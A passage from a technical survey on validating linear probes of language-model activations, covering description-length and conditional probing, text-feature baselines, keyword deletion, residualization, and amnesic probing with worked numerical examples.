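Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer the objection with an example about encryption. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. They adopt a measure called V-information, which limits the decoder to a chosen family V, such as linear probes. H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach, and the usable information is

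I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow as a network computes. For example, in Leung's negation task, Gemma's first eight layers made the sentiment usable by a linear probe without adding information that the word embeddings lacked.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how far the activations help to compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Their online code works as follows:

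1. Alice sends a first block of labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, p_i is the probe trained on them and S is the number of blocks, the total is

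L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1.

The table applies this to 1,600 requests labelled harmful or harmless, with invented losses for two layers.

| Labels | Layer 20, bits per label | Layer 20, total | Layer 2, bits per label | Layer 2, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.70 | 140 |
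| 401–800 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.40 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.15 | 120 |
| All | | 410 | | 610 |

Both probes end with the same loss, so their final accuracies would probably be similar. Layer 2's code is still 200 bits longer because its probe needs more examples to reach that loss. The code has no separate term for probe complexity, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, so a complex probe lengthens the code only if it learns more slowly. Voita and Titov also tried a code that explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and got similar results.

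They applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control tags on ELMo. Accuracy is in percent and code length in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75 percent longer. Across the ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, and the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

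The gap between the code lengths for the real and random tags widens from 129 kilobits at layer 0 to 602 at layer 2. Nearly 90 percent of that growth comes from the random tags, whose code gets longer because words become harder to identify, as with selectivity. The drop in the real tags' code length from layer 0 is a better estimate of what the layers add. At layer 1, that drop is 77 kilobits, or about 0.08 bits per word.

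Even that saving may not come from anything the network learned. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized the layers above them. For part of speech, the code shrank from 462 kilobits at layer 0 to 192 at the first trained layer and 294 at the first random layer, so the random layer produced 62 percent of the trained layer's saving. Voita and Titov put the untrained network's gain at less than half of the trained one's because they compare compression ratios, which exaggerate differences between short codes. For labelling phrases, random layers produced only 12 percent of the saving, so training clearly mattered there.

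A short code is not evidence against a shortcut, since a surface cue may be the easiest pattern to learn. If every harmful request were long, a probe could learn to rely on request length from a handful of examples. The researcher therefore also needs the code length for surface features. She also needs to know how each paper defines compression. Voita and Titov divide the uncompressed length by the compressed length, while *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the compressed length by the uncompressed length, so a lower number means stronger encoding.

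### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score, as Pimentel and colleagues did, can hide what the layer adds. Suppose half the words in a text are always nouns or always verbs, like "happiness" and "arrive", and half are ambiguous, like "run", with nouns and verbs equally common in both halves. A late layer has worked out the ambiguous words from context but no longer holds anything about the others. An ideal linear probe would have these losses, in bits per word:

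| Probe's input | Unambiguous words | Ambiguous words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Late layer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 bits, as if the layer added nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on the baseline and the activation joined end to end, then take the difference in loss:

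I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

In the example this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits, which is the whole contribution of context.

The same calculation works for the harmful-request probe with length as the baseline. If length agrees with harm in 90 percent of each class, the lowest loss a length classifier can reach is 0.47 bits per request. Adding a layer that carries only length leaves that loss unchanged, while adding one that represents harm perfectly reduces it to zero, a gain of 0.47 bits.

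That gain measures the layer rather than her existing probe. A probe trained on the activation alone can still rely on length, even at a layer that contains much more useful information. She still needs a conflict set to find out what her own probe uses.

Hewitt and Liang left open whether part of speech becomes less accessible in ELMo's second layer or only word identity does. Hewitt and colleagues revisited this question using conditional probing. The table gives the gain in bits over ELMo's word vectors.

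| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the drop between layers halved from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so much of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. The change was more visible in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer. Part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but with conditional probing, the part that depends on context persisted much deeper and only the part available from the embeddings faded. The profiles for sentiment and for names of people and places didn't change.

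In theory, the conditional gain can't be smaller than the subtracted gain, because a probe can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at layer 1 it is 0.01 bits smaller, which gives some idea of the error in these estimates.

### Gains from one layer to the next

Word embeddings are a fixed baseline, but a researcher can also ask what each layer adds to the layers below it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, did this with cumulative scoring. For each layer ℓ of BERT-large, which has 24, they trained a probe on a learned weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ. The layer's contribution is the rise in score when it joins the average:

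Δ_ℓ = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1).

They summarized each property by its expected layer, Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, leaving out layer 0. If a score rises by 6 points at layer 1, 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 10, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 10)/10 = 2.2. The properties appeared in roughly the same order as the stages of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

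For many properties, though, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to "heuristic shortcuts", meaning that shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases and only the hard ones need later layers. An expected layer thus averages over easy and hard examples, and a low value may mostly reflect how many easy ones the dataset contains. In a 12-layer version of BERT, 89 percent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

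Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, combined this approach with conditional probing. Their local gain is the accuracy of a probe on layers ℓ and ℓ − 1 together, minus the accuracy of a probe on layer ℓ − 1 alone. They computed it for seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. They separated words used as their usual part of speech from words used as an unusual one, such as a verb used as a noun. Identifying an unusual tag requires context, so one would expect these tags to emerge later.

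Unusual tags emerged earlier than usual ones, with the largest local gain at layer 1.3 on average, compared with layer 2.1. The first three layers supplied about 76 percent of the total gain for both, although measures against the embeddings peaked in the middle layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most useful features are "surprisingly shallow". A gain over the embeddings doesn't rule out a shortcut, because it shows only that context helped. That context could be just the word before "run", which a classifier that counts pairs of words could also use.

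The profiles also varied widely between the seven models, which differ in training data as well as language. Layer 1 supplied from 0 to 44 percent of the gain for usual tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that the residual stream can carry information past a layer. This would weaken local measures if a property became harder to read at one layer and easier again at the next.

### Gains and transfer compared

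A later layer's conditional gain doesn't determine how well an earlier probe transfers to it. In the toy network, layer 4 already predicts harm perfectly, so layer 20 adds nothing, yet the layer-4 harm probe fails at layer 20 because the network represents harm along a different direction there. A later layer could also add a lot of new information in directions perpendicular to an old probe's weights, in which case the gain would be large and the probe would transfer without loss.

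The gain measures whether a layer adds information to the baseline, while the transfer matrix shows whether a probe trained on one layer still works on another. Using both would help explain the divide between Gemma's early and late preference probes. A researcher could train a probe on layers 2 and 32 together and compare it with one trained on layer 32 alone. If adding layer 2 didn't help, layer 32 would still contain the information the early probe used, probably in another direction. If it did help, some of that information would be missing from layer 32 or harder to read there. Neither result would show whether the information was vocabulary, so the baseline would also need to include word counts.

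### Recent results on large language models

For some well-known probes, the text alone predicts the label almost as well as the activations do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the best score from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score from the full input. The space between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

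U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg computed floors for four published studies. Probes on Llama-2-Chat predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but short word sequences from the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent. Probes on Llama-2 that predicted the positions of places in New York City explained 22 to 36 percent of the variance, while character sequences in the places' names explained 33 percent. For places around the world, however, the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of the headroom above the floor.

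Marks and Tegmark's truth probes outperformed text features on new material. Classifiers trained on word and character sequences from statements comparing numbers scored at chance on Spanish translations (49 percent), while the probes reached 97 percent. Within the number datasets, however, the text features scored 97 to 99 percent, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the layer adds anything beyond the words.

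A strong detector can also look redundant when the baseline is already close to perfect. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from everything available without activations: the prompt, the answer, its form, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved error detection. When the models had to recall catalogue codes for security weaknesses and attack techniques, AUROC rose by only 0.002 and 0.004. But the code alone already predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

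The gain can also depend on which property the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for whether an answer was correct beat the best prompt-based baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. Probes for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat TF-IDF by 7.4 points, about four times the variation between test folds. Both gains are the probe's score minus the baseline's, so they may understate what the activations add.

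### How the choices change the answer

If the baseline omits a cue that the layer encodes, the cue's predictive value is counted as the layer's contribution. When Li and colleagues added the full text of Llama's response to their multiple-choice baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly, found a larger drop. Activations raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.153 over the model's output probabilities, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline included features of the question. The gain over a TF-IDF classifier that used the same 48 tokens, with question difficulty in both baselines, was 0.014, and its confidence interval included zero.

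The same study shows that a combined probe can barely use the surface features it is given. Its first combined probe received 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features, and the surface features got 0.011 percent of the weight. The combined probe therefore scored like a probe on activations alone, which reduced conditional probing to subtracting the baseline's score from the activation probe's score. Compressing the activations before adding the surface features fixed this. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate classifier on each kind of input and combining only their scores.

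Small samples can distort the gain in either direction. A probe on the joined input has more weights to fit, so it may overfit and produce a negative gain. A word-count baseline trained on too few examples will be too weak, so part of the measured gain will come from vocabulary.

The measured gain also depends on the probe family. With a linear baseline, the gain attributed to a layer includes any combination of features that a linear classifier can't compute, such as a combination of length and punctuation. How the labels are coded can matter as much. Garg re-examined probes on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe that labelled squares black, white or empty was right 74 percent of the time, below the 80 percent floor from knowing who had placed each disc. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99 percent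 against a floor of 81. The first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the activations added nothing about the board.

Finally, the gain can shrink because the data changed. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of noisy studies, then tested them on noisier ones. As a share of variance, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations still supplied about 95 percent of what was available.

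Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores and, if no single choice is obvious, reporting a series of baselines that each add features to the previous one. For harmful requests, the series could start with length, then add word counts, short word sequences and finally activations from an untrained copy of the model. If the probe's gain over the baseline remains after adding word counts but disappears after adding short word sequences, that would suggest the gain came from stock phrases.

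## Removing the cue and intervening on the model

A series of baselines can show that a layer provides information beyond stock phrases, but not whether the researcher's probe uses that information. She can test this by removing the suspected cue, either by editing the texts or by subtracting the cue from the activations. She can also test whether the model itself uses what the probe detects by changing the activations while the model is running and observing its output.

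### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

Wang and colleagues had good reason to suspect that their harmful-request probes relied on wording. On the datasets where the probes exceeded 98 percent accuracy, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word or short phrase as independent evidence, reached 84 to 100 percent, with most scores above 95 percent. To test whether the probes relied on wording, they had GPT-4o turn each harmful request into a harmless one with the same grammar and length, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes, which were trained on the original harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts, labelled 63 to 92 percent of the rewrites as harmful.

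GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping the harmless content but changing the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that the probes classified correctly.

| Model | Original dataset | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| | HarmBench | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6 | 96.0 |
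| | HarmBench | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| | HarmBench | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The content is harmless in both columns, so the difference must come from phrasing, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The last column still makes the probes look more accurate than they are, because in other tests they mostly labelled unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless too. A probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would do very well on the paraphrases. Without results for harmful content in equally unfamiliar phrasing, we can't tell how much the probes also responded to content.

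Changing the layer or the type of probe didn't help much. When Wang and colleagues trained on a different harmful dataset, first-layer probes detected 23 to 33 percent of AdvBench requests and last-layer probes 34 to 43 percent. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original probe on the harmless rewrites.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because the models correctly classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the original prompts when asked directly. But word counts also separate those datasets well, so a model that reacted only to alarming words could have scored as high. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

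Probes respond to single words as well as phrasing. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn mainly instruction patterns and trigger words. The rate was lower but still troublesome on OR-Bench, where Tsatsos found that probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The threshold may explain part of that rate, because Tsatsos also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. A false-alarm rate should therefore be reported with an AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

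### An AUROC far below 0.5 after deleting words

*The Illusion of Intent* tests probes for malicious intent on prompts with the most predictive words removed. It reports that AUROC falls from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, and it concludes that the probes rely on surface features. The probes clearly depended on those words, but the loss of signal can't fully explain the result, because it would only have lowered the AUROC to about 0.5.

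An AUROC of 0.10 means that the harmless prompts scored about 1.8 standard deviations higher than the malicious ones (d′ ≈ −1.8, from the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)). Something that remained in the texts must have strongly shifted the probes' scores in the wrong direction.

Deletion can create such a cue by itself. Suppose a probe adds 4 points for each alarming keyword and 0.1 points for every word in the prompt. A malicious prompt of twelve words, three of them keywords, scores 13.2, while a harmless prompt of eleven words scores 1.1. Without its keywords, the malicious prompt has nine words and scores 0.9, below the harmless one. If lengths vary little within each class, the AUROC drops from 1 to almost 0, although length contributed little to the original scores.

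A researcher can check whether deleting the keywords created the reversed cue by deleting the same number of words from the harmless prompts. If the AUROC then returns to about 0.5, the deletion created the cue. If it stays near 0, the cue was probably already in the data, masked by the keywords. Once she has matched the deletions, she can train a fresh probe on the edited prompts to see whether any usable signal remains. Without matching, the fresh probe could learn which prompts have lost words.

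Other probes have been much more robust. Lee and Kondor's toxicity probe kept its AUROC after keyword deletion, and the probes in *Structured but Silent* still far outperformed text-only classifiers on misleading queries. Researchers therefore have to measure keyword dependence separately for each probe and dataset.

### Changing the training data

A researcher who has found a shortcut can try to make it useless during training. *The Illusion of Intent* pairs malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary and trains a probe on the contrast. In a small pilot study, this made the probe more robust on other pairs of the same kind. This helps a mean-difference probe because whatever the shared words contribute to both activations cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

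Another remedy is to add examples for which the right answer is "none". Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed vision-language models on diagrams of coloured nodes, each labelled with a letter. One probe predicted the colour of node A from the activation for a single image patch. In pilot tests, it reached 100 percent accuracy on some patches by predicting whatever colour the patch contained. That answer is always right for a patch on node A, even without information about the letter.

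Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without a node A, for which the correct answer was a dummy class meaning "none". A red patch could now go with either "red" or "none", so its colour alone no longer determined the answer. They report that this solved the problem.

The dummy class may have solved only part of the problem, because it requires the probe to detect that the diagram contains a node A, but not that the patch shows that node. A probe could combine a general signal that an A exists with the colour of the patch and still be right on every patch of node A. Such a signal seems to be available, since in later layers other probes could count the nodes labelled A with better than chance accuracy from almost every patch. Swapping the letters on two nodes but keeping their colours would test for this shortcut.

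### Subtracting the cue from the activations

Editing texts to remove the cue is difficult when the cue is something like length or source dataset. The researcher can instead use residualization, which means fitting a regression that predicts the activation from the cue, subtracting the prediction, and training a new probe on the residual.

In the earlier model of an activation, h = m·u + c·v, where m is harm and c is length, each +1 or −1 and equally common. Let ρ be the correlation between them. Length then predicts part of harm, so a regression of h on c gives c·(v + ρu), and the residual is

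h − c·(v + ρu) = (m − ρc)·u.

This removes the whole length direction v but also some of the harm signal. The variance falls from 1 for m to 1 − ρ² for m − ρc.

| Requests where length and harm agree | ρ | Share of harm's variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

At 90 percent agreement, the test is still useful. If the activation represented only length, the residual would be zero and a new probe would score 50 percent. If it also represented harm, the residual would be m − 0.8c, which has the same sign as m, so without noise a probe could classify every request correctly. But for nine requests in ten, the size of the signal falls from 1 to 0.2, so realistic noise would cause many errors. At 100 percent agreement, the residual is zero whatever the activation represents.

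She can reduce the damage by including both harm and length in the regression and subtracting only the part it assigns to length. This works if length and harm vary separately across enough requests. If they always vary together, the regression cannot divide the effect between them, a problem called collinearity.

### Why the reasoning-mode test had to reach chance

Collinearity undermines the main result of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction (generalizing from observations) and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). Linear probes at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. When the researchers regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and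 the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, against 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

However, each problem was labeled according to its benchmark, with LogiQA as "deductive", ARC as "inductive" and αNLI as "abductive". A regression with a separate term for each benchmark therefore also has one for each label. It subtracts each class's average activation and leaves all three classes with the same average, apart from a small effect of the regression's penalty on large weights. A linear probe trained in the usual way can learn nothing from such data. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen represented the three types of reasoning perfectly, so the drop is not evidence that the original probe detected format rather than reasoning.

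The same problem affects another check by Sahoo and colleagues. Their probe for the source benchmark also reached 100 percent, but this was the original task with the classes renamed. They acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal and suggest removing only option count and response length. They did not run that version, which would have been more informative.

Their figure for option count also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3 percent of the time, and say this confirms that the number is easy to exploit. But 33.3 percent is chance for three equal classes. αNLI problems have two options and the others have four, so a simple rule could answer "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four. It would get all 250 αNLI and all 250 LogiQA problems right, or 66.7 percent of the 750 problems. A logistic regression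 can represent this rule, so the reported score suggests an error in the fitting or the reporting.

The probe remained almost perfect when the comparison included only the two benchmarks with four options. The number of options therefore can't explain the whole result, but the benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject matter and style.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by adding the difference between two class averages to its activations. They tested this on at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. It corrected 40.0 percent of them, compared with 31.7 percent for random directions (p = 0.286). With so few problems, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

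Format is still the most likely explanation for the perfect separation of three such different benchmarks. Confirming this would require problems in which format and type of reasoning vary independently, such as all three types of reasoning written in each of several formats.

### Amnesic probing

Residualization tests what a probe can find after the removal of a cue. To test what the model uses, a researcher can remove the information while the model is running. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammatical properties in BERT, as follows:

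1. Train a linear probe for the property and remove its direction w from every activation: h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²)·w. A property with several classes has several directions to remove.
2. Train another probe on the result, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common class. This procedure is known as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
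3. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
4. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions. The property matters only if its removal does more damage.

In the last layer, removing information about names of people, places and organizations lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0 to 83.1 percent, while random removal lowered it only to 92.6. A probe could also detect the start of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy. So a property can be easy to decode at a layer even if the model's word predictions don't depend on it there.

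INLP can remove much more than the cue. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and compared INLP with mean projection. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.1 before any removal.

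| Property removed | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | Mean projection | Random, same number as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage for all three properties, and random removal had almost no effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, and found drops of about 7, 23 and 4 points. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the large drops under INLP suggested.

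### Removing a cue the model never used

Even a precise removal can give a false result if the cue is correlated with something that the model does use. Suppose a model detects harm from direction u and ignores length. To test whether it uses length, the researcher trains a mean-difference probe for length on requests where the two agree 90 percent of the time. Its weights are proportional to v + 0.8u, because long requests are also mostly harmful. Removing that direction changes the model's harm signal from m to

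0.61·m − 0.49·c.

When a request's length and harm agree, the size of the signal falls from 1 to 0.12. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction, the model's accuracy would fall from 98 to about 66 percent. The researcher would conclude that the model had been using length, but her intervention had damaged its representation of harm and made it depend on length for the first time.

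Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features correlated with a concept even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. A probe that maximizes the margin between its classes will use the correlated features too if they help to separate the examples closest to the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on a classifier that detected number words in sentences and had learned to ignore sentence length. Removing length information eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping the removal as soon as accuracy dropped still left a classifier that depended on length. When length and the correct answer agreed in 80 percent of the removal data, changing a sentence's length shifted this classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points. Removing information about negation words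 caused similar damage to a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences and had not used that information.

They propose trying the removal on a model known not to use the concept, and distrusting any method that changes that model's behaviour. The harmful-request researcher can also estimate the length direction from requests in which length and harm are unrelated. Giving weight to u would then not help her probe predict length, so removing the probe's direction would leave information about harm intact.

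Another option is to change a property's value instead of erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on whether BERT treats the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. It scores each method from 0 to 1 on how completely it changed the subject's number and how little it disturbed the number of a nearby noun. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other noun alone. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but moves the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

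Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so an activation with that information erased is unlike any the network normally produces. The probes they used to score completeness were not trained on such activations either, which may make erasure look worse than it is. No method worked well at every layer.

### Refitting the probe after a removal

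Many researchers remove only the single direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows why the result of this removal is hard to interpret. It used small models that had to track a changing state, such as how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After removing the probe's direction, it trained a new probe on the same layer. On the bracket task in a transformer, the new probe scored 1.000, the same as before. On the odd-or-even task in Mamba, a recurrent model, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

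Removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by nearly a third but had almost no effect on the odd-or-even task. The information was still available in both cases, so these results don't show that the models needed the first property or that they didn't need the second.

For example, suppose an activation stores the same property twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model needs y whichever copy its later layers use, but the removal makes it fail only if they use the first.

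*Refit the Probe* then removed directions repeatedly with INLP. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering three objects, this reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Random removals of the same size reduced it by at most 4 percent. The models therefore did depend on this information, and the earlier near-zero effects had been misleading.

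The erasure was often incomplete, especially in larger pretrained models, where the new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. In one run of a small Mamba model, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to chance, but the model still solved the task, perhaps because it had also stored the answer in a nonlinear form.

With natural text, a refitted probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. Gilg and colleagues' refitted preference probes, for example, relied on cues that worked only within familiar topics. A successful refit therefore shows only that some information left in the activations predicts the label.

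Later layers can also recover information removed from an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues removed broad part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, and probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. The layer where a probe works best may not be the one where removal does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe peaked at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher who intervenes only at the layer where the probe works best may therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

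### When the model itself uses a surface cue

An intervention shows that the model uses something, but the more the intervention removes, the less precisely we can say what. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activations of the patches where their probes worked, using an average activation, and compared the effect with replacing the same number of random patches. In the middle and last layers of the vision encoder, this lowered the model's accuracy on node shape by 47 to 56 points more than the random replacement did. The model therefore needed those patches, but the replacement removed everything in them, including the node's letter and colour, so the result doesn't show that the model used the particular direction the probe had found.

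The random-replacement control failed for the number of edges because the probes beat chance at every patch in most layers. The targeted and random replacements therefore covered the same patches, and the difference between them was zero. When Yoshida and colleagues replaced only the half of the patches where the probes did best, the difference was 15 to 22 points in every layer except the language model's final one.

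Intervening on exactly the right direction still doesn't prove that the direction represents meaning, because models learn shortcuts too, as Singh's sentiment models did with capitalization. In MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" and "never". Suppose a model trained on it relies on those words, and a researcher's probe for contradiction finds the direction that represents them. Removing that direction would hurt the model, removing random directions would not, and a refitted probe might well fail, so the original probe could pass every check while detecting only negation words.

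The same applies to steering. It showed that Gemma used Gilg and colleagues' preference direction, but not whether the direction represented more than topic.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by running the intervention on a conflict set. For the contradiction probe, this set would include pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions, and contradictions without negation words. If the direction represents negation words, removing it should correct some of the model's mistakes on the first kind of pair and have little effect on the second. If it represents contradiction, removing it should make the model miss contradictions with or without negation words.
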